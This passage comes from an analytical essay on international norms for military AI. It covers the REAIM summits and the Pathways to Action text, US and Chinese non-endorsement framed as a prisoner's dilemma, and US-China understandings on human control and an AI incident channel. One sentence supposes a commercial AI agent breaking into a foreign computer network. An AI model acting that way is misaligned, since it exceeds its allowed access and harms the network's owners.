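The American record is less consistent. The Assembly approved the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay cast the two opposing votes. The administration's resistance to the UN therefore extends to a body that would only study AI. Outside the UN, it has been more selective. It declined to endorse the Paris declaration, and Vice President JD Vance warned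 against excessive regulation at the summit. A year later, about two weeks after A Coruña, it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told that summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

This administration's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration shows that it does not refuse every international declaration on AI. The New Delhi text was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation, while the Pathways text recommends specific steps inside armed forces. That difference could explain the two decisions, though the administration has not given this reason.

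### The prisoner's dilemma

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Waldersee at A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves when their adversaries may not. Jin used the same comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

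Suppose two rival powers, A and B, each choose between restraint (holding back a military AI system until they can control it well) and racing (deploying it as fast as possible). In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
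| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

This plausibly explains why rivals hurry to deploy military AI, but it poorly explains why they would decline to endorse the Pathways text, since a government could endorse it and go on racing. A purely selfish government might even prefer to do that, because it would gain some goodwill and give up almost no military advantage.

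Not all the recommendations involve a sacrifice. An army that tests its software properly is less likely to shoot at its own troops, whatever its enemy does. Horowitz and Kahn argue that armed forces at the moment want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and much of the Pathways text is advice on doing so. A crisis line helps both sides if neither wants an accidental war.

The pattern of endorsements also casts doubt on the explanation that states refuse because they fear falling behind an adversary. Ukraine has more reason for that fear than almost any other state, yet it endorsed the text while fighting Russia, which did not endorse it. The United States was already competing with China when it endorsed the 2023 and 2024 declarations.

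The dilemma applies to some extent if endorsing a declaration can hurt a government politically. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even in a non-binding text. Legislators, allies and journalists can quote a declaration back at a government that ignores it. This pressure is probably stronger in the United States than in China, where the press and the legislature rarely challenge the armed forces, so an American official could think endorsement would constrain the United States slightly more than China.

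But a government can decide whether to endorse without facing a dilemma. It compares the goodwill it would gain with the trouble of having its words quoted against it later, and neither depends much on what its rival does. The Biden administration had made responsible military AI part of its diplomacy, so it considered the goodwill worth having. The Trump administration values such approval less and sees more risk in international texts on AI, so it could reach the opposite decision even if its view of China had not changed.

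## Does the absence of the two powers weaken norms on military AI?

The absence of the United States and China probably weakens norms on military AI, but it weakens the detailed norms more than the basic one, which is that people should keep charge of the gravest military decisions. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and it can exist without a treaty. Both governments still say they accept the basic norm, and according to the US Treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a version of it in November 2026. But neither government has supported the practical advice on testing, training and record-keeping that makes up much of the Pathways to Action.

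### The case that it does

The most obvious argument that their absence weakens the norms is about coverage. Horowitz and Kahn call the United States and China the global leaders in AI, so a text that neither supports leaves out the armed forces likely to have the most capable systems. It also leaves out most of the states already using AI in war. Horowitz and Kahn point to Gaza and Ukraine as wars in which armies are using new AI tools, and of Israel, Russia and Ukraine, only Ukraine has endorsed the Pathways text.

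Their larger worry is a growing divide between diplomats, who focus on risks and restrictions in international talks, and armed forces, which are buying and using the technology. Over the long term, they argue, policy could stop reflecting how the systems work. In the near term, armed forces are deploying AI under haphazard policies, or none, with no chance to learn from each other.

The absence of the two powers makes both problems worse, because they have much of the experience that others want to hear about. Suppose a small air force has bought drones that recognise vehicles in video, and its officers want to know how much retesting a software update requires. An American test engineer could probably tell them at a summit, but the US delegation in A Coruña was much smaller than the one in Seoul.

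The two refusals may also have discouraged other governments from endorsing the declarations. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington, and to a lesser extent with Beijing, find it difficult to sign statements of principle that the great powers could oppose. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, writing for RSIS, describe the tensions at the time over a possible American annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

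### Did the refusals reduce other states' support?

That argument fits the fall to 35 endorsements at the close of the A Coruña summit and the absence of seven NATO members from the list. But endorsements rose slightly in 2024, when China declined and the United States did not. One great power's refusal therefore does not always lead others to decline, although the United States has far more allies than China, so its refusal could matter more.

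A vote at the United Nations three months before the summit counts against the argument. In the First Committee, the United States opposed resolution 80/58 on military AI, and no other NATO member voted against it. Those governments were evidently willing to disagree with Washington in public. The comparison is imperfect, because a government that votes yes at the UN joins well over a hundred others, while one that endorsed the declaration in A Coruña would have been among only a few dozen. The Greenland dispute had also grown more heated by the February summit.

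Ten more states endorsed the Pathways text between the closing session and July, knowing that the two powers had stayed out. Some of them may just have needed longer to get approval at home, but the refusals did not stop them.

There are other explanations for the fall. The UN researcher Yasmin Afina says that more concrete policies made some governments uncomfortable. If so, support would have dropped somewhat even with American and Chinese backing. RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the third summit for the second half of 2025, and that states lost some momentum during the delay.

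Some observers blame competition from the UN, where the General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI since 2024. RSIS calls this misleading, since REAIM's two founders sponsored those resolutions. Their sponsorship is good evidence that the UN process was not meant to oppose REAIM, but a foreign ministry that has just voted for a UN resolution on military AI may still see little need to endorse a separate declaration.

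The evidence does not clearly show how much each of these causes contributed. The American refusal probably led some allies not to endorse, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall in endorsements, because the states that dropped out were as different as Malaysia, Rwanda and Poland.

### Why the damage may be limited

RSIS says REAIM has "not necessarily" lost its relevance without the superpowers, because middle powers started the series and can keep it going. Horowitz and Kahn go further. They think middle powers should keep inviting the United States and China but should not worry about how much the two take part. The summits could offer training and practical rules to countries with little expertise of their own. They think it would be a mistake to scale REAIM back until American policy settles down.

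This is a convincing argument that REAIM can survive, but a less convincing one that its norms will reach the two largest military powers. Horowitz and Kahn accept that their plan could make a broad international consensus less likely.

Middle powers have some indirect influence because they buy weapons. The Pathways text recommends writing testing requirements into procurement. If the Dutch and Spanish defence ministries asked for a record of how a targeting system performed in bad weather, an American manufacturer that wanted their business would have to produce one. This would affect American firms more than Chinese ones, which sell little to European armed forces.

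The declarations never bound anyone. Their force is only political, so losing political support would hurt them most. An official in a small defence ministry who wanted money for testing could once have told the finance minister that even the Americans had signed up, but can't say that about the 2026 text.

The best-supported reply is that both powers still state similar principles, as China did in A Coruña and the United States did at the UN. They have also reached understandings with each other.

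### From Lima to Washington

On 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The two leaders also spoke of developing military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, which is close to the language of the REAIM texts but far less specific.

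The American side of the nuclear commitment outlived the Biden administration, since the United States restated it at the UN in late 2025.

The next step came with Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked with Chinese officials on a channel for AI incidents the weekend before, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day.

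ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments describing the same arrangement in slightly different words. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese version doesn't use the term. The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows how easily two separate accounts can diverge, even on a point that one side describes as agreed.

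Both versions promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. The channel might be used if a commercial AI agent broke into a foreign computer network, or if a military drone crossed a border by mistake. Neither government's sentence on the channel mentions armed forces.

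CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed, separately from the AI channel, to speed up work on military crisis communications. They were therefore pursuing with each other a measure in the Pathways text, which neither had endorsed. However, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging AI safeguards at the summit and Trump as resisting curbs.

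### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI and listed it among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the remarks.

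Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. In the broadest version, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

A rule that humans must be involved in every military decision would have very different effects from one that covers only the launch of a major operation. Suppose an admiral orders a swarm of drones into a strait with permission to attack warships. Under the first rule, someone would have to be involved each time a drone chose a target. Under the second, the admiral's order would be enough, and the drones could pick their targets alone. The word "involved" is also weaker than "control", since a person who glances at a screen and presses a button is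 involved but may have little control.

The Chinese account is even narrower and does not mention military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view rather than as an agreement, although elsewhere it uses the words "the two sides agreed" about an action plan for the wider relationship.

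Bessent may still have described a real understanding. Human control is long-standing Chinese policy, so Xi would have had little reason to object to the idea in conversation, and official readouts often leave things out. But the Chinese account confirms only the general principle.

Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding. The September fact sheet predates the Shenzhen meeting, so it cannot be the American record of it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions minimum guardrails for AI safety but does not list them. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

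The two leaders may have a chance to put something in writing when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, although AsiaOne mentions only trade in connection with that meeting. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

### Bilateral understandings compared with a REAIM text

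| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 | Pathways to Action, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | United States and China | United States and China | United States and China | 45 endorsing states by July 2026 |
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | AI incidents | Human involvement in military decisions | Testing, training, legal review, records and contacts between states |
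| Precision | One narrow principle | No public definition of an incident | Bessent's versions differ | Detailed steps with many qualifiers |
| Public wording | In each government's account | In each government's account, with different terms | Bessent's remarks and a general line from Xi | Full text |
| Outside checks | None | None announced | None announced | None |

The great advantage of the bilateral understandings is that they include the two states whose war with each other would be among the most dangerous. They also come from heads of state. An incident channel could be useful in a crisis even if the two states had not agreed on what responsible AI means.

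The Pathways text is clearly more precise and more open than the Shenzhen understanding. Anyone can read it, quote a paragraph to a defence minister and ask what the ministry has done about it. Nobody outside the two governments can do that with the Shenzhen understanding, because they have only Bessent's remarks to quote, and it is unclear which of those remarks state what was agreed.

None of these arrangements lets outsiders check compliance, and some would be hard to check under any conditions. An observer who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The incident channel is easier for the two governments to check, because each would know if the other failed to answer a call.

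Other countries get little from an understanding between two powers. Suppose an autonomous Chinese patrol boat rammed a Philippine ship. Manila could not use the incident channel, and it could not cite the Shenzhen understanding with any confidence about what it covers. The Philippines has endorsed the Pathways text, but China has not, so citing it would not help much either. In this respect, bilateral diplomacy does not make up for the great powers' absence from REAIM.

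### The UN talks and votes of 2026

Support for norms on military AI is widest at the UN, where almost four times as many states voted for resolution 80/58 as have endorsed the Pathways text. Voting for the resolution was easier than endorsing the declaration, because the resolution mainly called for continued talks. Still, the vote suggests that most governments remain interested in the subject.

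In February, RSIS hoped that the June 2026 Geneva exchanges, which the resolution set up, would revive some of the lost momentum. The exchanges could show where governments agreed but could not commit them to anything, because the resolution did not provide for negotiations. China's ambassador requested a consensus-based framework there, but requiring consensus would let the United States, which voted against holding the exchanges, block it.

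It is unclear how the two powers voted on military AI when the First Committee met again in autumn 2026. A vote count on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons gives a partial indication of wider opinion. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* is undated, but its figure differs from the 164 votes that the full Assembly recorded in December 2025, so it probably refers to the 2026 committee vote. If so, support for work on autonomous weapons has barely changed. The total does not show how the United States or China voted.

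### The fourth summit

In February 2026, when nobody knew whether there would be another REAIM summit, RSIS wrote that the choice of host would reflect the middle powers' political will to carry on without the United States and China. Kenya will host the first REAIM summit in Africa in April 2027. It is a plausible choice because it helped to host the Seoul summit and has endorsed the Pathways text. An African host also suits Horowitz and Kahn's proposal that REAIM help countries in the Global South build expertise.

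The summit may not need a fourth declaration. RSIS suggests REAIM should move away from outcome documents and focus on how to put safeguards into practice. Governments already have three texts to work from, and few have said publicly how they are following them.

Such a change would mean no new list of endorsers, so journalists and researchers would lose a simple measure of support, and governments would face less pressure to take a position. But it might make it easier for the United States and China to participate. An officer from either country could explain a testing method at a workshop in Nairobi without asking their government to endorse anything.
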